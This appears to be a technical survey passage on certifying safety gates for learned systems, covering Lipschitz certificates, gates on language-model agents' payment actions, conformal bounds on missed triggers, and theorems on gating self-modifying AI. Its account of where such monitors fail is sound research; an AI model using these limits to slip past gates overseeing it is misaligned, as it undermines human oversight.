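A high score alone is not enough for this test. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can be arbitrarily confident at a point and still have an arbitrarily steep slope there. In its construction, one class leads the other by A − nt, where t is the distance moved in a chosen direction. With A = 10 and n = 10,000, the confidence is 99.995% at the point, but at a distance of 0.001 the lead is zero and the confidence is 50%.

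So the designer needs a reliable bound on the slope. One way to get it is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch distances. The result is a valid bound but often much too large. Six layers that each at most double distances give L = 64, even if no input is stretched by all six. The certified distance in the example then shrinks from 0.03 to about 0.002. The designer can also build the network from layers that never stretch distances. Then L = 1 and a score of 0.62 certifies a distance of 0.12, though fewer inputs may score that high on a network with such a gentle slope.

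For images, a distance of 0.03 is tiny. In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and Euclidean distance, changing a single pixel by 0.03, about 8 of 255 grey levels, already reaches that distance. If all 10,000 pixels change equally, each can change by only 0.0003, less than a tenth of a grey level.

### What certification costs in coverage

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) measures how much coverage a gate loses by requiring such certificates. The gate guards software agents, in which a language model proposes actions such as approving a payment. It reads a record containing categories and numbers, and allows the action only if it would be safe for every record close to the one read. These records are much simpler than camera images, so this condition can sometimes be checked exactly.

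Delattre and colleagues use cases like the following to prove that separate certificates for two kinds of error do not add up to a certificate for both. A risk score of 0.46 is labelled "credit check", for which the policy allows scores up to 0.60. The label may be out of date, and the score may really come from a sanctions screen, where the limit is 0.52. The score itself may also be off by up to 0.10. Either error alone leaves the score within its limit (0.46 against 0.52, or at most 0.56 against 0.60), but together they can put it at 0.56 against a limit of 0.52. Likewise, separate proofs that a gate's decision survives a slight tilt and a slight darkening of a camera image do not cover an image with both.

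If nobody has written the policy down as rules, a network h with a slope of at most 1 is trained to be positive when the action is safe. The gate applies the Lipschitz test once for each label that might be the true one, and allows the action only if h is greater than ε = 0.10, the largest drift allowed for, under all of them.

They also prove that any sound gate must abstain near the unsafe boundary. Let m be the distance from a record to the nearest one for which the action would be unsafe. If m < ε, that unsafe record could be the true one, so a gate that guarantees safety for everything within ε must abstain. Its coverage therefore cannot exceed the share of cases with m ≥ ε. This bound follows almost immediately from the definition of soundness. A designer can raise it only by reducing ε, not by using a better network or a faster verifier.

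Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line, and its estimated distance from the line may be wrong by up to 1.3 m. A sound gate must then abstain whenever the estimate is more than 6.7 m, although an aircraft with an estimate of 7 m is probably still within the limit.

Delattre and colleagues compare four ways of certifying a decision:

| Method | When it applies | What the certificate covers | Time per decision |
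|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check of the policy | The policy is a set of linear rules | The policy itself | Under 1 microsecond |
| Lipschitz margin | The designer can train the gate | The trained gate | 7–17 milliseconds |
| Random smoothing, which combines the gate's answers on many noisy copies of the input | Any gate, even one whose workings are unknown | The smoothed gate, with a small chance of error | 10–132 milliseconds |
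| Exact solver | Small ReLU gates, offline | The trained gate, with no loss from loose bounds | Seconds |

The test used 6,032 payment records that were safe as read but unsafe somewhere within the allowed error. A gate that applied the exact policy to the record as read allowed all of them. The exact check and random smoothing allowed none. The Lipschitz gate allowed 1.5%. Its certificates were valid for the network, but the network had learned the policy imperfectly, so the certificates were sometimes wrong about the policy.

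The learned gates had low coverage. On a card-payment policy that Delattre and colleagues wrote, the Lipschitz gate allowed 27–37% of the cases that were safe throughout the neighbourhood, and random smoothing allowed only about 7%. On ordinary traffic, the exact check cleared 57% of payments and 46% of decisions based on machine telemetry, while the learned gates cleared 2–14%. Delattre and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the gates' learned margins, because an exact solver certified every case that was safe throughout the neighbourhood.

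### Confident answers that contradict each other

A Lipschitz certificate concerns a single input and its surroundings. Athavale and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every pair of nearby inputs. The obvious requirement, that nearby inputs always get the same class, is impossible for any useful classifier, because two almost identical inputs on either side of a class boundary get different answers. Their 2024 paper therefore applies the requirement only where the network is confident. For a threshold τ and a distance ε,

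|x − y| ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ ⇒ class(x) = class(y).

The 2026 paper weakens this by applying it only when conf(y) > τ as well. The weaker version suits a gate better because the gate abstains when y has low confidence, so the class the network would have chosen doesn't matter.

A network with one input x and two class scores, x and 0, shows the difference between the two properties. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is more than ln 3 ≈ 1.10 away from zero. Two inputs confidently assigned to opposite classes are therefore more than 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 apart, so the weaker property holds for ε = 1.5. The stronger property fails because x = 1.1 gets a confident answer, while x = −0.4, which is 1.5 away, gets the other class with a confidence of 0.60.

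To check a property of pairs of inputs, the verifier runs two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network. Softmax complicates this because solvers like Marabou handle only functions made of straight-line pieces. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues replaced softmax with an approximation whose error grows with the number of classes n and is at most (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ, where δ is the error in approximating a simpler curve. With three classes and δ = 0.005, the bound is 0.18, so to prove the property at a confidence of 0.90, the solver has to prove it for the approximate network at 0.72.

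The 2026 tool, TwoSafe, works with the class scores before softmax. If a class has a probability above 0.9, its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20, a linear condition on the scores. TwoSafe also tracks the difference between the two copies directly, which keeps the bounds on it tight.

The largest network in the 2026 tests recognises human activities from 561 sensor measurements and has 500 ReLU units. With inputs scaled to run from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.01, the results were:

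| Confidence threshold | Confidence required of one input | Confidence required of both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample in 11 seconds |
| 0.7 | Out of memory | No answer in 2 hours |
| 0.8 | No answer in 2 hours | No answer in 2 hours |
| 0.9 | No answer in 2 hours | Proof in 11 seconds |
| 0.99 | Proof in 2.5 seconds | Proof in 7 seconds |

(The counterexample at 0.6 also settles the entry to its left, because a pair that breaks the weaker property breaks the stronger one too.)

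A designer can use such results to choose a threshold. On a small credit-scoring network, the 2024 method found counterexamples below a confidence of 0.70 and proofs above 0.75, so a gate set at 0.80 would have the guarantee. If each image in a camera sequence is within ε of the last, the guarantee would mean that the gate cannot accept "left" and then "right" without abstaining in between.

The property ensures consistency but not correctness. A network that answers "straight" with full confidence for every image satisfies both versions. The networks covered by these proofs are also still far smaller than those that process camera images. The 2024 experiments used networks with up to 50 neurons, and 500 ReLU units is a large advance on that. But the image networks in the verification competition have millions of parameters, and the verifiers used there prove properties only around individual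 images.

### Confidence far from the training data

A gate should abstain when the input is nothing like the training data. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ordinary ReLU classifiers almost always become highly confident far away from their data.

The reason, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) restates, is that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line crosses a limited number of boundaries and then stays in one region. From there, each class score changes at a constant rate, and the lead of the fastest-growing one increases without limit unless the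 leading classes tie. If the lead grows by 0.5 per unit of distance in a two-class network, the confidence is 73% at distance 2, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20.

A verifier therefore cannot prove that these networks' confidence stays low everywhere beyond some distance from the data, because the claim is nearly always false. Images are a partial exception because pixel values are bounded. According to the survey, this prevents an image from moving far enough away for confidence to become arbitrarily high. For such inputs, Hein and colleagues proposed a training method that lowers confidence away from the data, and they reported that it worked surprisingly well.

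Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs remains common. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to make or collect stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs, for instance by adding noise or taking images from unrelated datasets, and to penalise high confidence on them. This may also lower confidence on many other inputs, but it does not prove anything about inputs nobody has tried.

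To get a proof, the designer has to build the limit into the score. Suppose the network has K classes and a top probability c(x), and d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest training image. Define a new score

c′(x) = 1/K + (c(x) − 1/K) · exp(−d(x)²/s²),

where s is a length that the designer chooses. Since c(x) is never more than 1, the new score is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · exp(−d(x)²/s²), whatever the network does. With three classes and a threshold of 0.50, this bound drops below the threshold once d(x) is greater than about 1.18s. The gate then provably abstains on every input beyond that distance, including all those on which the network itself is confident.

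This also lowers scores closer to the data. At a distance of s/2 from the data, a confidence of 0.95 drops to 0.81. A larger s reduces this drop, but an input must then be farther from the data before abstention is guaranteed.

The design's weakness is that it treats distance as difficulty. In the grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image by a distance of 10. Changing a 10 by 10 patch, which could be an obstacle on the taxiway, by 0.5 moves it by only 5. A gate based on pixel distance would therefore abstain on the brighter image before the one with the obstacle. Measuring distance between the network's internal features may help with brightness, but the guarantee no longer holds, because the network can map an unfamiliar image onto familiar features.

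*Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a mathematical example of the same problem. A learner must infer a periodic function from data covering 0.61 of a period. Once it has found the repeating rule, the data determine the answers in some distant regions but not in others. The inputs with determined answers were on average farther from the training data than the rest (1.16 against 0.82), and an ensemble of networks disagreed more about them. Low distance and low disagreement were both worse than chance at identifying the determined answers. However, the function is artificial, and the result depends on knowing the rule.

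### The missing specification

The detection claim covers all inputs beyond the competence boundary, and nobody knows how to write that set as a formula over pixels. A verifier needs such a formula because the input region is part of the problem it solves. If someone had a formula that could be computed from the image alone, the gate could use it instead of a learned confidence score.

Simple regions are poor substitutes for the set of rainy images. Most verifiers can handle a box, in which each pixel has its own range of values. But rain can make almost any pixel lighter or darker, so a box that contains every rainy image of a runway also contains clear ones. A proof that confidence stays low throughout that box would also prove that the gate never acts on those clear images. A box small enough to exclude them would also exclude most of the rainy images.

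Boxes around individual images, by contrast, are too small. In the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, an indoor robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. A camera mount that slips by two degrees has turned 8,000 times as far. A new kind of object on the taxiway is not a small change to any training image.

Delattre and colleagues used the timestamps in their records to check how often drift exceeded the certified distance of 0.10. It did so when data about a payment card were more than about 10 seconds old. As they relaxed the limit on the age of the data, the share of unsafe actions that got through rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, although the certificates remained correct.

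Even within the certified distance, a proof guarantees only that the gate's answer will not change, and that answer may be wrong. In another test, Delattre and colleagues trained gates to recognise fraud from real transaction labels instead of written rules. Under deliberate manipulation, an uncertified gate let through about 48% of the fraud. The Lipschitz gate still let through 41%, because its certificate is of little use when the original answer is wrong. Random smoothing cut the figure to 4.4%, but it certified only 40% of the legitimate transactions, compared with 72% for the Lipschitz gate.

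### A model of the camera as the specification

There is a good reply to the missing-specification objection. The competence boundary is hard to describe in terms of pixels but easy to describe in terms of the aircraft's true position, so the designer can add a model of how the camera turns positions into images. Let g(p, θ, z) be the image that the camera records at cross-track position p and heading θ, where z stands for light, weather and everything else that affects the picture. Let f be the network's estimate of the position, c its confidence score and 1.3 m the tolerated error. Leaving heading errors aside, the detection claim becomes

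for all p, θ and z in the stated ranges: if |f(g(p, θ, z)) − p| > 1.3, then c(g(p, θ, z)) < τ.

If g is also a network, the verifier can combine g, f and c into one network. The input region then has a few dimensions instead of one per pixel, which makes the search much easier. Combining them also removes the circularity, because the formula uses the true position, which is not available to the gate at run time.

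A benchmark in the competition already does most of this for a taxiing aircraft. It joins an image generator to a steering controller to form one network with about 203,000 parameters and four inputs: position, heading and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier has to show that the steering command stays within a stated band around a linear formula. A confidence score could take the place of the steering command in this property.

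The reply depends on the generator being able to produce every image that matters. In this benchmark, two numbers must represent all possible light, weather, runway surfaces and camera faults. A kind of shadow missing from the generator's training data will probably also be missing from its output. If the perception network learned from similar data, the proof leaves out exactly the unfamiliar cases that the gate is meant to catch.

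It also assumes that each generated image shows the intended position. Another benchmark in the competition tests this for images of a vehicle ahead by checking that the distance given to the generator matches the distance visible in the image. But a second trained network estimates the distance from the image, so the check relies on that network being right.

Physical models avoid some of this. MetaRoom computes its images from dense three-dimensional scans of rooms, using the geometry of the camera. An engineer could treat the shadow of a wing similarly, since it depends on the position of the sun and the shape of the aircraft. The reply seems right for known hazards like this, and a proof could cover every sun angle, while a test covers only a few. The model doesn't help with hazards that nobody thought to include.

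### From the verified model to the running code

Most verifiers treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers, but the computer on the aircraft rounds at every step. The rounding errors depend on the hardware, the software library and the order of additions. The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 because of this problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that the earlier rules accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only approximately, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct.

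The organisers now run each counterexample through a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets its points, but the counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another machine.

For a gate, this matters when a score is very close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a score that is 0.49998 in the verifier might be 0.50003 on the aircraft, and the gate would act on an input for which it was proved to abstain. The designer can allow for this by proving that the score stays below 0.499 and that rounding changes it by less than 0.001. Larger changes, such as compressing the network to run faster or resizing the camera images differently, need a new proof because the old one is about a different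 function.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In 2026 the organisers recorded one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from a new tool with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. These counts include answers that lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although the AI coding assistant Claude Code wrote it in two months.

This record can miss false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some benchmarks now contain hidden counterexamples to catch such errors, and the organisers eventually want to require every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

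## Statistical bounds on missed triggers and where they stop holding

A designer who cannot define the set of inputs beyond the competence boundary can still collect examples of them. The scores on past failures show how sensitive an alarm must be to catch most future ones. Conformal calibration uses these scores to bound missed triggers. The bound holds for any network and any score, however poor, but only if future failures resemble the recorded ones in a precise sense.

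### Setting the threshold from recorded failures

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects. For a gate, the method is easiest to explain with an anomaly score, which is high when something seems wrong. The gate triggers when the score reaches the threshold.

The designer runs the system, compares its estimates with the truth, and keeps the cases in which the error exceeded the tolerated bound. Suppose there are 99 of these, and the designer sorts them by anomaly score from lowest to highest. The failures with the lowest scores are the hardest to detect. If the five lowest scores are 0.21, 0.24, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36, and the designer sets the threshold at the fifth, the gate triggers at any score of 0.36 or more.

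The bound assumes that the 99 recorded failures and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have occurred is equally likely. The next failure's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The gate misses it only if its score is below the fifth-lowest recorded score, which puts it in the bottom five ranks, so the probability of a miss is at most 5/100, or 5%. In general, with n recorded failures and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, the probability of a miss is at most k/(n + 1).

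With 99 failures, the lowest bound on missed triggers is 1%, unless the gate always triggers. Reaching 1% requires setting the threshold at the lowest recorded score. A bound of 0.1% requires 999 failures.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next. But 99 failures recorded in summer are not exchangeable with one recorded in winter if winter failures tend to have different scores.

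The argument does not depend on the quality of the score. If the score were a random number, the bound would still hold, but the gate would also trigger in about 95% of the cases where the network was right. When Luo and colleagues deliberately used worse scores, false alarms increased but the miss rate did not.

Luo and colleagues claim a 5% bound from 30 failures, and the formula allows it, since 1/31 is about 3%. This may seem surprising, because a fixed alarm that catches all 30 failures in a test has not been shown to have a miss rate below 5%. An alarm that misses 5% of failures would catch all 30 with probability 0.95³⁰, or 21%.

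The conformal bound averages over all the samples of failures that the designer might have collected, so the miss rate can be higher for a particular sample. With 99 independent failures and the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the gate's actual miss rate is 5% on average, but there is a 44% chance that it is above 5% and a 9% chance that it is above 8%. Someone approving a particular aircraft will probably want more than an average. Setting the threshold at the second-lowest score gives 96% confidence that the actual miss rate is below 5%, but it also causes more false alarms.

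### From one decision to a whole run

A taxiing aircraft makes a new decision with every image, so a bound for one decision does not cover a whole run. If each of 20 decisions has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 64% when the errors are independent, and it could be as high as 100% if no run has more than one error. The images are also correlated, so 99 bad images from one rain shower are closer to one independent failure than to 99.

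Sinha and colleagues solve this by recording at most one anomaly score per run, taken when the error first exceeds the tolerated bound. Runs in which the error never exceeds the bound are left out of the sample of failures. If the runs are independent, so are the recorded scores, and the argument about ranks applies to them.

In a new run, the gate succeeds if it triggers at or before the first excessive error. Only one comparison per run can therefore result in a miss. This holds because the fallback keeps control once it takes over. If the gate returned control to the network, it would also have to catch the first excessive error after each return, which the bound does not cover.

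Their bound is

P(miss | fault) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV(P, P′).

A fault is an error beyond the tolerated bound, δ is a tolerance the designer chooses, and n is the number of calibration runs with a fault. P is the distribution of the aircraft's state, the network's estimate and the anomaly score at the first fault in the calibration runs, and P′ is the distribution of the same quantities in use. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ assign to the same event. With δ = 0.04, n = 99 and P = P′, the bound is 5%.

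The same three terms limit the overall chance that the aircraft leaves the runway, provided the controller always keeps a path open into a recovery set. This bound is cautious because it assumes a fault in every run.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method with 100 calibration runs and 900 test runs in a flight simulator. Each run began in clear weather, and the simulator then set the type and severity of the weather and when visibility began to fall. The anomaly score came from a network trained to reproduce clear morning images. The observed miss rate stayed within every bound they tried, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero for bounds as low as 5%. With a 10% bound, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed.

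A 5% bound on missed triggers without constant alarms requires about 20 runs with faults, so at least that many of the 100 calibration runs must have had one. This is very few compared with the 40,000 images used to train the network. But the calibration and test runs came from the same random weather generator, so they were exchangeable by design. The experiment supports the mathematics and the software, but it doesn't test whether trials at one airport are exchangeable with next year's operations there.

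### Calibrating the switch to a learned fallback

Sinha's fallback is a brake, which doesn't need calibration of this kind. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) covers a fallback that is itself a learned policy and may be wrong. In the paper's simulation, a car has to overtake another while avoiding oncoming traffic. The ordinary controller drives straight ahead and ignores the other cars. A learned value function estimates the safety margin the fallback could maintain from a given position, and the fallback takes over when the estimate gets too low.

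To check the value function's estimate of the margin, they took one random state from each of 10,000 simulated runs, let the fallback drive from there, and measured how much the estimate exceeded the actual margin. They subtracted the 94th percentile of these overestimates from every future estimate. If future states are exchangeable with the sampled ones, the corrected estimate is too high in at most 6% of cases.

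But using the correction breaks this assumption, because the car now switches earlier and so reaches different states. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this, and the problem shows up in their results. Across 50 trials, the ordinary controller alone crashed or left the road 46% of the time. With a fallback, the rate was between 2% and 22%, depending on which of five trained models they used. The model with the largest correction had the 22% rate. They suggest that it switched so early that the fallback had to drive in situations it had rarely met in training.

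Their solution is to freeze the finished system and recalibrate on whole runs. If k of N independent runs end in a violation, their estimate of the chance that a further run stays safe has a mean of (N − k)/(N + 1). An ensemble of the five models had two violations in 50 runs, which gives 48/51, or 94%. This figure includes every effect of the switching, but it applies only to that threshold and that distribution of starting positions, so changing the threshold requires a new set of runs.

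### Calibrated predictions from images

Some gates are designed to predict an error before it occurs. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, trained networks to estimate from recent camera images how likely it is that a vehicle will be safe a given number of frames later. They tested the networks on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical car.

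Their calibration sorts the predictions into bins of equal size. It draws many random samples from each bin and compares the average predicted probability in each sample with the share of cases that turned out safe. The bound for the bin is a gap that 95% of the samples stay within. The average bound was 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart and 0.063 for the physical car, and the bounds held in 96% to 99% of tests.

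If the predictions in one of the racing car's bins average 0.90 and the bound is 0.09, the share of safe cases in that bin is probably between 0.81 and 0.99. The bound applies only to averages over a fixed set of data, so the bin could contain both a straight section of track, where the car is almost certain to be safe, and a sharp bend, where it has an even chance.

It also doesn't bound missed triggers. When Mao and colleagues used their predictors to classify cases as safe or unsafe, the predictors labelled 17% to 29% of the racing car's unsafe cases as safe at a horizon of 60 frames, and 34% to 54% at 180 frames. To limit these errors, a designer would have to calibrate on the unsafe cases alone, as Luo and colleagues do.

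### When the controller or the weather changes

The total variation (TV) term in Sinha's bound covers every way faults in use can differ from those in the calibration runs. If TV is 0.2, a 5% bound becomes 25%. Sinha and colleagues point out that nobody can bound this term tightly without further assumptions.

The controller may differ between calibration and operation. Suppose a human pilot steers during the calibration runs and keeps the aircraft within a metre of the centre line. The sample then contains only faults that occur near the line. If the automatic controller lets the aircraft drift up to 4 m from it, faults that far out may have lower anomaly scores than any in the sample, and the gate may miss them.

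Sinha and colleagues avoid this by using the same controller for calibration as in operation. During calibration, a supervisor with access to the aircraft's true position triggers the fallback as soon as the error becomes too large. They prove that this makes the total variation term zero if the distribution of weather and other conditions stays fixed. The calibration runs are also safe, because the supervisor never misses a trigger. On a real taxiway, the supervisor needs an independent and accurate measurement of the aircraft's position.

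If the weather changes instead, the designer can reweight the sample. Suppose 80 of 100 recorded faults occurred in rain and 20 in snow, and the aircraft moves to an airport where those proportions are reversed. Each rain fault gets a weight of 0.25 and each snow fault a weight of 4, so that snow makes up 80% of the total weight. The designer then sets the threshold using the weighted scores.

Weighting requires knowing the new proportions and knowing that snow faults at the new airport have the same distribution of scores as those in the sample. It also reduces the effective sample size. By the usual measure, (Σw)²/Σw², the 100 weighted faults are worth about 31 equally weighted ones. Weighting cannot account for faults in fog if the sample contains none.

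Online adaptation needs neither the proportions nor exchangeability. With scores between 0 and 1, a target miss rate ε and a step η, the system lowers the threshold by η(1 − ε) after each missed fault and raises it by a much smaller amount, ηε, after each fault it catches. The threshold cannot drift far outside the range of the scores, because below 0 the gate catches everything and above 1 it misses everything. After T faults, the average miss rate therefore differs from the target by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), whatever the order of the faults.

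The guarantee requires the system to learn of every fault, including those it missed, and to see a great many of them. With η = 0.05, it takes 1,000 faults to guarantee an average miss rate within about two percentage points of the target. A spam filter could learn this way, but an aircraft could not, because it would have to miss faults to correct its threshold. The guarantee also allows misses to cluster, for instance at the start of every winter.

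Mao and colleagues tried an adaptation method that needs no feedback. It makes several altered copies of each image and adjusts the safety classifier until its answers on the copies are consistent and confident. They tested it on visually distorted images produced by their own forecasting network. For the racing car, the classifier labelled 0.4% of unsafe images as safe when the images were normal and 53% when they were distorted. Adaptation reduced the error rate on distorted images to 7%. For the cart, it reduced that rate only from 22% to 17%. These gains are useful, but the method provides no bound on the error rate. Because it favours confident answers, it would not correct a classifier that is confidently wrong on every copy.

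### An average can hide one bad condition

Suppose 90% of faults occur in rain and 10% in low sun, when the aircraft's shadow falls across the image. A gate that catches every rain fault but only half of the low-sun faults has an overall miss rate of 5%. It meets a 5% bound even though its miss rate in low sun is 50%.

The direct solution is to calibrate separately for each condition. Luo and colleagues build on a version of conformal prediction that does this, although their only categories are safe and unsafe. Separate thresholds for rain and shadow would give each condition its own bound. But the gate has to identify which condition it is in, and each condition needs its own sample of failures. A 1% bound in each of ten conditions requires 990 failures, 99 from each, including the rarest.

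A designer who doesn't know the conditions in advance can use a cruder method, which is to set a strict bound on the overall miss rate. If that rate is at most 0.5%, the miss rate in any group that makes up at least a tenth of all failures is at most 5%, because even if every miss fell in that group, its miss rate would be at most 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. The 0.5% bound needs 199 failures, with the threshold set at the lowest score among them. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions, no method does substantially better when the guarantee has to cover every possible group above a given size.

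If the groups keep shrinking, the guarantee eventually has to hold for each individual input. Vladimir Vovk had already proved that, when every individual input has probability zero, no useful method can provide such a guarantee from a finite sample without assumptions about the distribution. His theorem and Foygel Barber's are about prediction sets, but the reasoning transfers easily to an alarm.

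A gate that guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% at each individual image will abstain nearly always. For any image x that the network gets right, we can imagine a second world that differs only in a tiny region around x, where the network is wrong. If the region is small enough, a calibration sample will almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the designer sees the same data in both worlds and builds the same gate. The guarantee requires this gate to trigger at x at least 95% of the time in the second world, so it must do so in the first world too, where triggering is a false alarm. The same argument applies to almost every other image.

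Digital images are finite in number, so each has some probability, but it is so small that the argument still works in practice. Assuming that similar images have similar errors avoids this problem. This assumption may well hold for haze, which thickens gradually. It is less plausible for a shadow edge that the network mistakes for the centre line, because a small movement of the edge can change the estimate a lot.

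### Learning what is unfamiliar without examples of it

All these bounds depend on recorded failures. Many monitors have none and learn only from familiar images, as the image-reproducing network in Sinha's experiment did before calibration. According to Sinha and colleagues, Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that in a number of settings, a program cannot learn to detect unfamiliar inputs this way.

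In this theory, the learner trains only on familiar inputs but is tested on both familiar and unfamiliar ones. Detection counts as learnable if, with enough training data, the learner gets close to the lowest error rate its type of model can achieve, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

In a small example, all the training images show a clear runway. At airport A, 60% of the images in use are unfamiliar and show snow. At airport B, 60% are also unfamiliar, but they look exactly like clear runways because the camera mount has slipped. At A, the best rule accepts clear images and makes no errors. At B, the best rule rejects images that look clear, which is wrong for 40% of images, whereas accepting them would be wrong for 60%. The training data are the same for both airports, however many clear images they include, so the learner must use the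 same rule at both. At one of them, that rule will do much worse than the best one.

The theorem depends on how much the world is assumed to vary. If the designer can rule out airport B, the difficulty disappears, and Fang and colleagues also give other conditions under which detection is learnable. The theorem also concerns unfamiliar inputs, which are not the same as inputs beyond the competence boundary. It does not apply to conformal calibration, because that method uses examples of failures. However, someone has to produce those failures first, and the bound covers each kind of failure in proportion to its presence in the sample.

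### How misses accumulate

If a gate misses 0.1% of faults and the aircraft has 1,000 independent faults over its working life, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep this chance below 1%, the miss rate per fault must be about 0.001%. A conformal bound at that level needs 99,999 recorded failures.

The faults may not be independent. In the most extreme case, the gate catches all 1,000 faults with probability 99.9% and misses all of them with probability 0.1%. The expected number of misses is still one, as it would be if the faults were independent, but the risk of a disaster that hits every aircraft at once is much higher. Conformal calibration bounds the chance of missing each fault, but it doesn't bound the correlation between misses.

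Luo and colleagues think correlation between misses matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely need a collision warning more than once. They accept that it may matter to a company with a large fleet, because the same snowstorm could cause every car's alarm to fail on the same morning. They found no strong correlation between misses in two sets of real driving data. This is encouraging, but such data provide little evidence about rare events that affect a whole fleet.

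### Scrivens's theorem on gates for self-modifying systems

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) presents a theorem that starts from accumulation but concerns a different kind of gate. A system repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, and the gate accepts or rejects each one. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ, the true positive rate.

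Scrivens wants the sum of all the δₙ for such a gate to be finite, so that the gate has a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change. He also wants the sum of all the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops improving. According to his theorem, a gate based on a classifier cannot achieve both if δₙ shrinks at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p > 1.

The proof begins with a single step. Let A be the set of feature values that the gate accepts, and let P⁺ and P⁻ be the distributions of these features for safe and unsafe changes. Then δ is the probability of A under P⁻, and TPR is the integral over A of the ratio dP⁺/dP⁻, again under P⁻. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives

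TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where β is between 0 and 1 and C depends on how different the two distributions are. Suppose δₙ = 1/n² and β = 3/4. Then TPRₙ is at most C/n^1.5, and these terms add up to about 2.6C over all steps. After a finite number of accepted improvements, the system almost certainly stops changing.

The theorem has several assumptions. Any set of feature values that has positive probability under safe changes must also have positive probability under unsafe ones. The Rényi divergence between the two distributions must be finite at a high enough order, which limits how extreme their ratio can be. The distributions must stay the same as the system changes, although Scrivens gives a weaker version of the theorem without this condition. The risk must also shrink fast enough. Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier may meet both requirements when δₙ = 1/(n ln² n), which has a finite sum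 but shrinks more slowly than the theorem requires.

He also calculates a limit on how many safe changes any classifier can accept, on average, in a finite number of steps. If the features of safe and unsafe changes have bell-shaped distributions one standard deviation apart, and the δₙ may add up to 1, the limit over a million steps is at most 87, assuming every proposal is safe. A gate that accepted half of those proposals would accept 500,000.

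### The experiments and the Lipschitz ball

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifier gates on a 240-parameter network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. All 18 failed. One gate accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected every change after step 42. A deep network that classified all its training examples correctly still accepted many unsafe changes in use.

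The failures show that these classifiers were bad at the task but are weak evidence for the theorem. Most of the gates kept a constant error rate, which adds up to infinity however good the classifier is. In three further simulated robots, the features of safe and unsafe changes were only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations apart. At a separation of 0.09, with bell-shaped distributions, a gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes can accept at most about 1.3% of safe ones, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

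His alternative starts from a controller already shown to keep the robot at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of test scenarios. The gate applies the Lipschitz test to the controller's parameters. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the robot's path, any parameter change smaller than r = m/L leaves the robot clear of the obstacles in those scenarios. The gate accepts exactly these changes, which form a ball of radius r around the original controller. In the main experiment, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so r was 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe.

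The comparison with the classifiers is unfair because the changes in the ball test were about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers were tested on. At the classifiers' scale, a typical change has a length of 0.155, about 21 times the ball's radius, and the ball gate would accept fewer than one in a million. At the smaller scale, a gate that accepted everything would also have scored 500 out of 500.

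To make larger changes, the system can move to the edge of the ball, have the new controller checked in full, and draw a new ball around it. This worked in most tests, but in one of five runs with added obstacles, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. Scrivens had estimated L there by sampling, and a sampled estimate can be too low. He proves values of L for networks with up to 17,408 parameters, but at that size the proved radius is only 0.00003. For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, he again relied on estimates.

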